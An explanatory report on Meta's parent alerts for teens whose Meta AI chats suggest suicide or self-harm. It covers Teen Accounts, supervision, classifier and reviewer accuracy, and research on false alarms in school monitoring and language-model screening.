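# Meta's alerts to parents when teens discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI

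## Meta AI, Teen Accounts and parental supervision

On 16 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, announced that it would alert some parents when their teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, which are optional controls that link a parent's account to a teen's if the teen agrees. Najib and Dunn (2026) reported in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* that the rollout would begin the same day. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), the alerts will start in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada and reach supervising parents elsewhere by the end of the year.

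### Meta AI and AI characters

Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers typed or spoken questions. Since April 2026 it has run on Muse Spark, a large language model (a program that has learned from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company first put the model into Meta AI's own app and website, and in May began extending it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its AI glasses. Meta promotes the chatbot for planning trips, shopping, coding and answering health questions, and calls health one of the top reasons people turn to AI. McKay, in *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users*, put its audience at a billion people a month in 2025, counting both adults and teens.

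Teens who use Instagram can reach Meta AI without searching for it or downloading anything. It appears in their list of direct messages alongside their real friends, according to *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Users can also bring it into a group chat by typing "@MetaAI" and a question, according to ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*. A conversation with Meta AI may therefore be a long private exchange or a single question in a chat among friends.

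AI characters are a separate product from Meta AI, which is an assistant with no invented life story. The characters are chatbots on Meta's apps with their own personas, some created by Meta and others by users. Common Sense Media's testers, who posed as teens, encountered characters with names like "Big sis Billie", and some characters claimed to be real people who had seen the tester in a school hallway.

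Teens currently can't use Meta's AI characters. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, promised parents a switch to turn off their teens' one-on-one chats with the characters. In January 2026, Meta updated that post to say it would pause teens' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. According to Meta's current help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, users under 18 can chat only with Meta AI. The July alerts concern Meta AI, which is the only Meta chatbot teens can use during the pause unless they have passed for adults.

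### Teen Accounts

Instagram's minimum age is 13, except in Australia, one of the four launch countries, which has banned social media for under-16s, as RTTNews noted. Elsewhere, a 13-year-old can join without a parent's approval. Meta automatically places every user it believes to be under 18 in a Teen Account, a restricted account type it introduced on Instagram in September 2024.

The restrictions are default settings. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* gives them as follows.

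| Setting | Default on a Teen Account |
|---|---|
| Privacy | The account is private, and the teen approves each follower |
| Messages | Only people the teen follows or already has a connection with can write; Instagram blurs images that it suspects contain nudity |
| Tags and mentions | Only people the teen follows can tag or mention them |
| Comments | The strictest filter hides potentially offensive comments and message requests |
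| Content | A "13+" setting, which takes film ratings as its model and also applies to Meta AI's answers |
| Time | A reminder to close the app after 60 minutes a day; from 10 pm to 7 am Instagram mutes notifications and shows a reminder to leave |

Meta initially made accounts private by default for everyone under 16 but, among 16- and 17-year-olds, only for those newly signing up (*Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts*, 2024). The time settings are only reminders, so they are weaker than they may sound to a parent. A teen who dismisses a reminder at two in the morning can keep using the app, including Meta AI, unless a supervising parent has chosen to block access during those hours.

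Teens aged 13 to 15 need a parent's permission to make any of the default settings less strict. Those aged 16 and 17 can loosen most of them on their own, but Meta says no teen can loosen the 13+ content setting without a parent's permission. Parents can give permission only through parental supervision.

Some of this may soon change in the United States. Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states in August 2026, and ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reported that under-18s would see many changes on Instagram and Facebook as a result.

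All of these measures depend on Meta knowing which users are teens. Meta starts with the birthday a user enters, which can be false. It therefore asks for proof of age in some cases, such as when a teen tries to use a new account with an adult birthday, and it runs software that estimates whether a self-declared adult is a minor. MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026) reported in November that Meta was extending this detection worldwide. When the system concludes that a user is between 13 and 17, Meta moves the account into the teen category regardless of the birthday on file. A teen whom the software misses keeps an adult account, without the defaults described above.

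### How parents set up supervision

Parents can see any of what a teen does on a Teen Account only if the family also sets up supervision, which both the parent and the teen have to accept.

Either a parent or a teen can start supervision. A parent opens Family Center, the section of Meta's apps and website that contains the supervision tools, selects the teen's profiles and sends an invite. A teen can also send a parent a request. Supervision begins only when the other person accepts, and an invite expires after seven days. According to Meta's *Set up supervision*, the teen must be 13 to 17 (14 to 17 in some regions) and the parent must be over 18. Only one parent or guardian can supervise a given teen, so in a household with two parents, only one can receive the chat alerts.

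One invite can cover several apps, and the parent needs a profile on only one of them. Meta lists Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads, its virtual-reality platform Horizon and the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reported the recent addition of the Meta AI app in October, nearly three months after the alerts began. WhatsApp, where people can also talk to Meta AI, is not on the list.

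Teens under 16 have a practical reason to agree to supervision, because it is their only route to looser settings. If a parent turns down their request, they cannot change any of the safety settings until they turn 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the incentive is mostly the opposite. They can loosen most settings on their own if they are unsupervised, but supervised teens of any age need a parent's approval, according to Instagram's guidance. A parent who wants to supervise an older teen therefore has to persuade them to give up some of this freedom.

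Either the teen or the parent can end supervision at any time, and Meta notifies the other. Blocking the other person on the app has the same effect. According to Meta's *Remove supervision*, a teen who ends supervision has 24 hours to reverse the decision and cannot link to a different parent during that time. A teen who wants to keep a conversation with Meta AI from a parent can therefore end supervision first, but the parent will be notified, which in some families would prompt the questions the teen hoped to avoid.

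While the link is in place, the parent gets a dashboard in Family Center. For Instagram, it shows how long the teen spent on the app on each of the past seven days, whom they follow, who follows them, whom they have blocked, and their privacy, message and content settings. The parent can also see who the teen has chatted with in the past week, and can set a daily limit or a nightly cut-off that locks the app. Since April 2026, the parent has also been able to see a list of the broad subjects the teen has raised with Meta AI, under headings such as "School" or "Health and Well-being". Meta calls these topic insights.

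Meta's *Support your teen with supervision* says that parents cannot see a teen's private messages, chat history or conversations with Meta AI. They can see the list of topics, as can the teen. Previously, a parent could learn that a teen had asked about "Health and Well-being". With the chat alert, the parent can also learn that something in a particular conversation pointed to a risk of suicide or self-harm.

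### Self-harm, suicidal thoughts, attempts and imminent risk

Meta's alerts cover suicide and self-harm together, under one kind of notice. Clinicians and researchers separate several conditions within that phrase.

- **Self-harm** is deliberately injuring oneself, with or without an intention to die. Where there is no such intention, researchers speak of non-suicidal self-injury.
- **Suicidal thoughts** are thoughts of ending one's own life. They range from a passing wish to be dead to a worked-out plan, and many people who have them never act on them.
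- **A suicide attempt** is an act of self-injury that a person carries out with at least some intention to die, and survives.
- **Imminent risk** means signs that a person may be about to attempt suicide.

One teen can fit more than one of these descriptions, and the literature groups the first three under the term "self-injurious thoughts and behaviors". But these situations call for different responses. A teen who injures themselves to cope with distress may have no wish to die, and a parent who takes the alert as news of a suicide attempt may frighten the teen out of talking. A teen at imminent risk needs someone with them immediately, and possibly an ambulance. Meta sends its alerts to parents, but for imminent risk it is building a way for Meta AI conversations to lead to a report to emergency services.

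The distinction between suicidal thoughts, past attempts and immediate danger also matters for reading statistics, because the groups differ greatly in size. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, a 2025 study by Burke, Bettis and colleagues of parents who used a commercial monitoring app, cites survey figures showing that approximately 20% of American high school students report having seriously considered suicide and 9% report having attempted it. The group with suicidal thoughts is therefore more than twice as large as the group with past attempts, and far larger than the number of students in immediate danger on any given day. The figures are self-reported and cover only American high schools, so they are a rough guide for the other three launch countries.

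Suicide deaths are much rarer than either, but suicide ranks high as a cause of death at these ages because so few young people die of any cause. Burke and colleagues list it as the second leading cause of death in the United States for ages 10 to 14 and the third for ages 15 to 24.

In several studies covered by their review of earlier research, some 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injurious thoughts or behaviors said they had never told a parent. They told friends more often than adults. When researchers asked parents and children the same questions, parents reported fewer episodes than children did. So a substantial minority of parents do not know, and a teen who depends on a parent to find and pay for a therapist and drive to appointments may go without treatment.

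### How many teens use chatbots

Some teens may tell a chatbot things they have not told a parent. A 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 64% of teens use AI chatbots and about three in ten use them daily, according to a *Parents* magazine article excerpted in 2026 by HomeWord, a family-advice site.

There is less evidence on emotional support. The same article cites a Common Sense Media finding that 33% of teens have some kind of relationship with AI. That category is broad, so the figure does not show how many teens turn to a chatbot in distress, let alone how many mention suicide to one. Both figures also cover chatbots in general, so neither gives the number of teens who confide in Meta AI.

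## How a chat with Meta AI leads to a parent alert

Suppose that Callum, a 15-year-old in Leeds, has an Instagram Teen Account that his mother supervises. He asks Meta AI to help him word an apology to a friend. When the friend doesn't answer, he tells the chatbot that it doesn't matter, since he won't be around much longer anyway. He may be thinking about suicide, or he may mean that his family is moving to Bristol in August, which he hasn't mentioned in the chat.

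Callum is invented, but Meta has publicly outlined how it would handle his message. Nearly all of that outline comes from a few paragraphs in Meta's July announcement, which press reports of the launch largely repeat.

### The chatbot's reply

Meta AI replies to Callum before anyone else is involved. Meta says that if a teen hints at thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot points them to crisis helplines and suggests talking to a parent or another trusted adult. Meta is revising these replies with feedback from clinicians. Until July the process ended with the chatbot's reply, and Callum's mother would have heard about the chat only if he told her. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, noted that the alert removes or at least reduces the need for the teen to tell a parent.

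Meta AI also declines to answer some questions from teens, but a refusal probably doesn't prevent an alert. In April, Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) said that a topic appears in a parent's topic insights even if the chatbot didn't respond to the question. It also said the coming alerts would cover a teen who "tries to engage" in conversations about suicide or self-harm, which suggests that an attempt is enough to trigger one. The July announcement doesn't specify whether parents are alerted when the chatbot refuses to answer.

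### The classifier

Meta says it worked with parents and experts to decide which conversations warrant an alert, then built "a dedicated AI system" to find them. This system is a classifier with a separate job from the chatbot's. Classifiers of this kind usually give each text a score, and the operator sets the score above which a text is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more teens who only hint at suicide or self-harm, but it also flags more teens who don't mean either.

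Meta has not published its cut-off or the "signals developed with experts" that it says the alerts are based on. It also hasn't said how much of a conversation the classifier processes at once, which would matter in Callum's case. His last sentence is worrying on its own. Read with the apology, it could come from a boy who is sulking about a quarrel or from one whose quarrel has made things much worse. If he had asked Meta AI about schools in Bristol the week before, that chat would support the harmless explanation, but only if the classifier or a reviewer had access to it.

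### What warrants an alert

The announcement gives one example of a conversation that warrants an alert: the teen's messages contain "a clear reference to hurting themselves, even if that reference is subtle". "Clear" and "subtle" seem to conflict, so the most sensible reading is that the meaning has to be clear but the words can be indirect. For example, a teen might write that nobody will have to worry about them after this week. This doesn't mention suicide, but most adults would understand it the same way. Callum's message has two plausible meanings, so it would not meet that standard, though it would if any hint were enough.

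The announcement's other descriptions of what triggers an alert vary in breadth. The title refers to "signs of distress", which could include a teen crying over an exam. In the summary, Meta promises to tell parents if their teen "discusses suicide or self-harm", which would include a teen writing an essay on suicide prevention. In the main text, the chat has to suggest that the teen "may be at risk". This is the narrowest description and the only one that Meta connects to the experts' signals, so it is probably the closest to how the system works. Najib and Dunn similarly described the trigger as a conversation that Meta believes suggests the teen may be considering suicide or self-harm.

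Many cases are still unclear. A passing wish to be dead is a suicidal thought, but it isn't a reference to hurting oneself. A teen might also describe self-harm that ended two years ago, ask how to help a friend who self-harms, or write a first-person short story about self-harm. Meta introduces its example with "such as", so these chats may or may not qualify, and it has given no examples of chats that don't.

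### Human review and unclear intent

If the classifier flags Callum's chat, any alert to his mother comes after a human review. Meta says that people review every flagged chat first because it understands how distressing an alert may be for a parent. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) calls this a "careful review process", but ConnectSafely is a supporter of the approach. Its chief executive, Larry Magid, says in Meta's announcement that he advocated for it.

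Meta has not promised to keep the reviewers. It says they will check flagged chats "as we continue to improve our detection", so it could drop the check, or apply it to fewer chats, once it is satisfied with the classifier. A worldwide release will create pressure to do so, because it will bring more flagged chats, in many more languages than the first four countries required.

Reviewers can stop a false alert, such as one about a teen who was quoting a song. But they see only the chats that the classifier has flagged, so they can't catch any that it missed.

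Callum's reviewer has a sentence with two possible meanings and no way to tell which was intended. Meta's rule is to err on the side of caution, so it alerts the parent. Meta accepts that some parents will receive alerts when there is no real cause for concern. It calls this approach "the right starting point" and says it will keep monitoring the results.

This rule matters more than the example of a clear reference, because it lets an unclear one trigger an alert too. Once the classifier has flagged a chat, an alert requires only that the reviewer can't rule out a risk to the teen. Meta hasn't said how much doubt counts as ambiguity, which affects how many alerts parents get. Almost any remark that a classifier would flag could be read as either innocent or alarming, so a reviewer who applied the rule literally would dismiss very few chats.

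In *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), the February post that introduced the search alert, Meta said it wanted to avoid unnecessary notifications because too many would make them less useful overall. The July announcement repeats the commitment to err on the side of alerting parents but leaves out the warning about too many notifications. It also mentions no exception for a teen who has told the chatbot that they are afraid of the parent who would receive the alert.

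### What the parent sees

The alert tells Callum's mother about the possible risk but does not include the conversation. The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) reported that the alerts leave out what the teen wrote and only prompt parents to talk to their child. The article is not wholly reliable, since it also says that Meta had no confirmed plans to expand internationally, whereas the announcement promises a global release. But on this point it agrees with Meta's supervision guidance, which says that parents cannot see a teen's chats with Meta AI.

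Leaving out the text protects Callum's privacy, but in his case it also prolongs the misunderstanding. The reviewer who read his sentence doesn't know about the move to Bristol, and his mother, who does, has to ask him what he meant because she hasn't seen the sentence. If she could see it, she might guess his meaning at once, or she might know that he has been dreading the move for months and worry more.

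The text of the announcement doesn't give the wording of the notice, so it is unclear whether a parent can tell an alert about self-harm from one about suicide, or can tell when the reviewer was unsure. Both would affect how a parent starts a conversation with their teen. Topic insights won't help parents much, because a heading such as "Health and Well-being" could refer to a question about sleep.

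With the alert, Meta sends resources from experts on how to approach the conversation. In its announcement, Meta doesn't include these resources or name who wrote them, and it doesn't say how the alert reaches the parent. It does say that the chat alerts build on its search alerts, which it described earlier as going out by email, text message or WhatsApp, depending on which contact details it has, and also as a notification in the app. Tapping the notification opens a full-screen message that explains the reason for the alert and offers the resources as an optional next step. Callum's mother probably sees something similar.

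### What the teen is told

Callum may know that such alerts exist. Social Media Today reported in July that Meta would notify teens as well as parents about the change. Meta had also planned to tell both parents and teens in supervised families about the search alert before sending the first ones.

The announcement doesn't say whether Meta tells a teen when it alerts their parent. If it doesn't, Callum finds out when his mother comes to talk to him. By then he may have forgotten a notification about the feature from weeks earlier, and he may believe that she has read the whole chat. Topic insights are more open, since the teen can see the same list as the parent.

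### How the search alert differs

Instagram already blocked searches for terms clearly associated with suicide and self-harm before it began alerting parents. A teen who tries one sees helplines and local organizations instead of results. The search alert, which Meta announced on 26 February 2026, notifies parents when a teen repeatedly tries such searches, which Meta defines as "a few searches within a short period of time". According to Meta, relevant searches include phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest the teen wants to harm themselves, and plain terms such as "suicide". Meta chose the threshold after analyzing how people search on Instagram and consulting its Suicide and Self-Harm Advisory Group, but it has not published the number of searches or the length of the period.

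The search alert relies on repeated searches because one search might be idle curiosity, while several in quick succession make that less likely. Meta has not published a minimum number of messages for the chat alert, so a single sentence may be enough, and the system has to work out what it means.

A teen who is researching an essay and types "suicide" into Instagram's search bar several times in ten minutes could set off a search alert, because the searches don't show why the teen made them. If the same teen asked Meta AI for help with the essay, the request would include the purpose, and a reviewer could dismiss the flag. The search alert would also have missed Callum, because he made one remark to a chatbot and searched for nothing.

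| | Search alert | Chat alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A few attempts to search for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period | A conversation with Meta AI that suggests the teen may be at risk |
| Human review before sending | Meta mentions none | Every flagged chat, while Meta improves its detection |
| Delivery | Email, text message or WhatsApp, plus an in-app notification | Not specified |
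| Notice to teens about the feature | Yes, before launch | Yes, according to Social Media Today |
| Announced | 26 February 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| First countries | US, UK, Australia and Canada, planned for early March | US, UK, Australia and Canada, from 16 July |
| Wider release | EU, Brazil and India in May; worldwide by 13 August | Promised worldwide by the end of 2026 |

### Countries and apps as of December 2026

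The chat alert went live in the four launch countries on the day Meta announced it. In Australia it reaches fewer families because the country bans under-16s from the platform. Capital Brief, an Australian business news site, reported that the measures there apply to 16- and 17-year-olds with Teen Accounts.

Meta has promised to release the chat alert worldwide by the end of the year, and the history of its search alert suggests that it can. The search alert became available worldwide 168 days after Meta announced it. Meta announced the chat alert on 16 July, and 168 days after that is 31 December. As the search alert reached new regions, Meta added a dated update to its February post. The July post has no such update, so as of early December Meta has confirmed that the chat alert is running only in the first four countries.

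It is unclear which apps the alert covers. Meta announced that it goes to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Stuff described the plan as specifically for Instagram. But 9to5Mac's *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* and The News International both reported that it covers conversations with Meta AI on Instagram, Facebook or Meta Horizon. These accounts may be compatible, because Meta's wording specifies which parents get the alerts but not which app the teen was using. A parent who supervises a teen on Instagram could in principle be alerted to a chat on Facebook.

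On 29 October, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta was bringing the search alert to Facebook and would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), published the same day, described a feature that "spans Instagram, Facebook, and Meta AI". Both reports put the search alert on Facebook, but they could mean either that the chat alert was being extended to parents who supervise on Facebook or simply that it was available on Instagram, where it had been running since July. In the Scripps News description, "Meta AI" could mean the chatbot wherever it appears or the separate Meta AI app, which Meta had brought under parental supervision in October.

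Meta's pages for parents don't settle whether the chat alert covers Facebook, because Meta doesn't seem to keep them current. In late November, *Helping teens have positive connections*, Meta's guide to Facebook and Messenger, listed topic insights but neither the search alert nor the chat alert, although Bell had reported a month earlier that the search alert had arrived on Facebook. In September, Meta's equivalent guide for Instagram listed the search alert but not the chat alert, which had been live on Instagram for two months.

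Instagram is therefore the only app where the chat alert is certain. Facebook has probably had it since October. The only evidence for Horizon is the two July reports, and none of these sources lists Messenger as having the chat alert, although the topic insights are available there. WhatsApp is the least likely to have it, because Meta's supervision tools don't cover it. If Callum had typed the same sentence to Meta AI in WhatsApp, his mother might not have received an alert.

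### What Meta has not disclosed

Several facts that would help parents and researchers judge the system are missing from Meta's announcement.

- **The number of alerts.** Meta gives a yearly total for its reports to emergency services, but none for alerts to parents, whether about chats or searches.
- **Accuracy.** Meta has published neither the share of alerts that concerned a teen who was really at risk nor the share of at-risk teens whose chats the classifier flags. The reviewers' work must already produce a related figure, namely how many flagged chats they dismiss.
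- **The time from message to notice.** If Callum types his sentence at eleven on a Friday night, his mother might hear within minutes or on Monday. The delay matters most for a teen at imminent risk, and in July Meta was still building the means to refer Meta AI conversations to emergency services.
- **The reviewers.** Meta doesn't say whether they are employees or contractors, what training they have, whether any are clinicians, or whether they work through the night. Nor does it say whether they see the flagged message alone or the whole chat.
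- **Storage.** A flagged chat is a sensitive record about a child, and Meta gives no period after which it deletes the chat or the reviewer's decision. Those decisions would also be useful for training the classifier, and Meta hasn't said whether it uses them that way. If the reviewer had dismissed the flag on Callum's chat, neither he nor his mother would have any way of knowing whether it stayed on file.

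## False alarms, missed cases and unsupervised teens

An alert to Callum's mother is a false alarm if his family is moving to Bristol. If he was thinking about suicide and the classifier didn't flag his sentence, he is a missed case. Meta has published no figures for either error, but researchers and journalists have measured both in similar systems. Many cases may also be missed even when the classifier works, because Meta can alert only parents who have set up supervision.

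### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Suppose a classifier sorts a large batch of chats, and clinicians then work out which teens were really at risk. Three numbers describe how well the classifier did.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that it flags. At 90%, it flags nine of every ten chats in which a teen is at risk and misses the tenth.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless chats that it leaves alone. At 98%, it wrongly flags two harmless chats in every hundred.
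- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are right. A parent who has just received an alert wants to know the same figure for alerts, because it is the chance that their child really is at risk.

Positive predictive value depends on the other two numbers and on the base rate, which is the share of all chats that show real risk:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

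The top of the fraction is the number of real cases that the classifier flags, and the bottom adds the harmless chats that it flags by mistake. Engineers can improve sensitivity and specificity, but they can't change how rare the real cases are. When real cases are very rare, even a small error rate on harmless chats produces more false flags than true ones.

### An invented example

In an invented example, teens have 100,000 chats with Meta AI, of which 1,000 show real risk, a base rate of 1%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 99,000 chats. Only 31% of its flags are correct, even though it handles 98% of harmless chats correctly.

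Meta's reviewers then read the flagged chats. A strict reviewer might send alerts for 95% of the true flags and 25% of the false ones. A cautious reviewer, who alerts the parent when in doubt, might send them for 99% of the true flags and 50% of the false ones.

| | Right | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags before review | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Alerts from a strict reviewer | 855 | 495 | 63% |
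| Alerts from a cautious reviewer | 891 | 990 | 47% |

The more cautious reviewer finds 36 more real cases but also raises 495 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra case. Neither reviewer can catch the 100 real cases that the classifier didn't flag.

A lower base rate would make the flags much less reliable. If only 100 of the 100,000 chats showed real risk, the same classifier would flag 90 of them along with 1,998 harmless chats, so just 4% of its flags would be right. Meta hasn't published the share of chats that show real risk, but it is probably low. Instagram said in a February statement quoted by The Verge Today that only a small minority of teens look for material about suicide or self-harm on the app.

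The example also suggests that Meta needs a specificity well above 98%. With the cautious reviewer, 1% of harmless chats end in an alert. A teen who had two harmless chats a week with Meta AI would then cause about one false alarm a year, and many parents would probably stop trusting the alerts.

### Messages that are hard to judge

Some errors come from messages that even a careful adult would find hard to judge. A girl might paste in the chorus of a song about wanting to disappear and ask Meta AI what the singer means. She may be curious, or she may have picked the song because it describes how she feels, and her question would be the same in both cases. Her next messages would often show which is true, so a reviewer who has the whole chat can judge this much better than one who has only the flagged message.

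Monitoring software has repeatedly raised false alarms over schoolwork, even though homework should be easier to recognize. A boy who asks why Romeo and Juliet die, and says he needs 600 words on it by Thursday, has made his purpose clear. Gaggle scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported that homework caused more than 200 Gaggle false alarms in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated there in 2024, said the program flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

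When a teen asks Meta AI what to do about a friend who talks of dying, the friend may be in danger, but the alert would go to the parent of the teen who asked. That parent could still help, for instance by calling the friend's family. But Meta's alert leaves out the conversation, so the parent would at first believe that their own child was at risk. Sometimes that would be true, because some teens who ask about "a friend" are asking about themselves.

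Teens often type slang and dark jokes. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) used a list of words and phrases to flag possible references to suicide in text that teens typed on their own phones. Trained staff read all 8,247 flagged entries from one group of teens at elevated risk and found that only 53% were related to suicide. Among those, jokes and exaggeration were the most common category, at about 20%. An estimated 14.5% expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behavior in a way the staff judged to be serious.

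That last category is narrower than what Meta looks for because it excludes passive wishes to be dead and self-harm without suicidal intent. Still, a teen who types "kms" (short for "kill myself") after failing a quiz is usually expressing frustration about the quiz. But a teen who jokes about suicide may still be at risk. Bloom and colleagues note that their staff judged only whether an entry read as a joke, not the writer's risk.

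Fiction can also cause false alarms. A school in Vancouver, Washington, called a student named Bryn to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. Chatbots add a complication, because a teen who gets no answer to a direct question may ask it again as part of a story.

Asking the teen can help clarify an unclear message. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that does this. When its software detects a possible risk, the chatbot says it is concerned that the student is at risk of serious harm and asks whether that is right. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is and helps with a safety plan, while school staff get an automatic message. If the student says no, someone from the company's clinical team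 reviews the chat within 24 hours.

Meta's announcement doesn't describe such a step, though one would have given Callum a chance to mention Bristol. But a teen who wanted to keep a parent from finding out would also answer no, and a day is a long wait for someone at imminent risk.

### Error rates of school monitoring software

Schools in the United States have used monitoring software for years. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitor students online. Good figures on its accuracy are rare because the companies don't disclose their rates of false alerts.

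The Associated Press obtained the Lawrence figures through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Gaggle also looks for violence and nudity, so the figures aren't specific to suicide or self-harm. Officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

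Human review doesn't guarantee that most alerts will be right. Education Week (2021) reported that Gaggle uses trained reviewers to decide which flagged content to alert schools about. If it was still doing so in Lawrence, most of the alerts its reviewers approved there turned out to need no action. Meta's reviewers may do better, since they look only for suicide and self-harm.

Within a year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver's school district, about 10% of enrollment. At the arts school Bryn attended, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students. These figures include any justified alerts, but a general-purpose chatbot that alerted a tenth of supervising parents every year would be hard to defend.

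Some evidence suggests that monitoring helps. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 US counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon, a program that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm, with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in both groups before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and region.

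That difference may be too large to be due to software alone. Districts that pay for monitoring may also hire more counselors, and county figures can't show whether the students Beacon flagged were the ones who benefited. The study cautions that its evidence of cause and effect is limited. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in January 2025 that there was too little data to know how well such tools identify students at risk. It also warned that biased software may misjudge particular groups of students, which a single overall error rate would hide.

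### Error rates of language models

Language models can use context that a keyword list can't, so they should handle homework and song lyrics better. The published results are mixed and depend heavily on the kind of text researchers use.

Bloom and colleagues compared their word list with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 171,468 phone entries from 22 high-risk teens. Staff had marked 749 of these entries, or 0.44%, as related to suicide. Both methods found 86% of the marked entries, but only 57% of the word list's flags and 36% of the model's were correct. Both had a specificity above 98%, so the high share of false alarms was probably due to the low base rate. In a group of younger teens at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries concerned suicide, and the word list's overall performance was considerably worse. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini,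 but the base rate would be just as low.

The closest comparison to Meta AI comes from real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model that screened the same conversations flagged all six and five harmless ones, so 55% of its flags were right, and its specificity was 99.2%. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. The same screening would probably be right less often on a general-purpose chatbot, because its users are less likely to mention suicide.

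In that study's 20,000 sessions, a separate safety classifier missed 80 in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot itself usually offered crisis resources, which limited the consequences. *Beyond Simulations* estimates that only about three to six sessions were missed by both. Meta AI's helpline messages could serve as a similar backstop, but they wouldn't alert parents.

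Changing a model's instructions can also reduce missed cases but increase false alarms, or do the reverse. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* tested models on 100 transcripts from a German crisis helpline for young people. In one test at the lowest risk level, a model given no worked examples in its instructions had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%. With a few examples, its sensitivity fell to 50% and its specificity rose to 92%. Meta must also choose between more missed cases and more false alarms when it sets its cut-off for alerting parents.

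Researchers often test self-harm screening on Reddit posts, which are easy to collect, but the results are hard to generalize. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that a group of models working together missed 10% of posts from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged about 23% of posts that counted as safe. Many of the wrongly flagged posts came from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, where the writers may well have been in distress. The system missed the same five posts under every setting, which suggests those posts were ambiguous.

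*Beyond the Flag* (2026) notes that its Reddit data, drawn from crisis forums, can't be used to predict how many alerts a deployed system would send or how many would be right, because most ordinary messages carry no sign of risk. The two studies of everyday phone text and real chatbot sessions are a better guide. They suggest that about half of Meta's flags, or fewer, are right before a person reviews them, but this estimate comes from other systems, and Meta's own figure could be higher or lower.

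### Alarm fatigue and Meta's case for caution

People who receive too many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of UK professionals, found that false alarms seemed to be common and that an animal or a leaf could set off a sensor. It suggests that repeated false alarms may make human error more likely. One respondent said that installing smart cameras was easier than organizing people to respond to them.

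Unlike staff in a control room, most parents will receive few alerts, so they are likely to give the first one their full attention whether or not it is correct. Alarm fatigue is most likely among parents whose teen writes grim fiction or jokes about death every week. After five false alarms, such a parent may well ignore the next alert, even if it is real.

Meta's reviewers are more like the control-room staff. In the invented example, they read 2,880 flagged chats, more than two-thirds of them harmless. Bloom and colleagues found that suicide-related text made up the largest share of teens' phone entries between midnight and 6 am, when tired reviewers would be most likely to make mistakes. Reviewers who are unsure send the alert, which protects against some of these mistakes.

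Meta accepts some false alarms in order to be cautious. The best argument for this policy is that a false alarm may lead to a frightening evening and an awkward talk, whereas a missed case may end in a death. In the invented example, caution is worthwhile if missing a real case is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, and most parents would say that it is.

However, few of the 36 extra cases would have ended in a death, because most teens with suicidal thoughts never act on them. An alert also helps only if the parent responds well, and Burke and colleagues' survey of parents is relevant to how likely that is. And a teen who has been through one false alarm may stop confiding in Meta AI, or in anyone, and a later case would then be missed.

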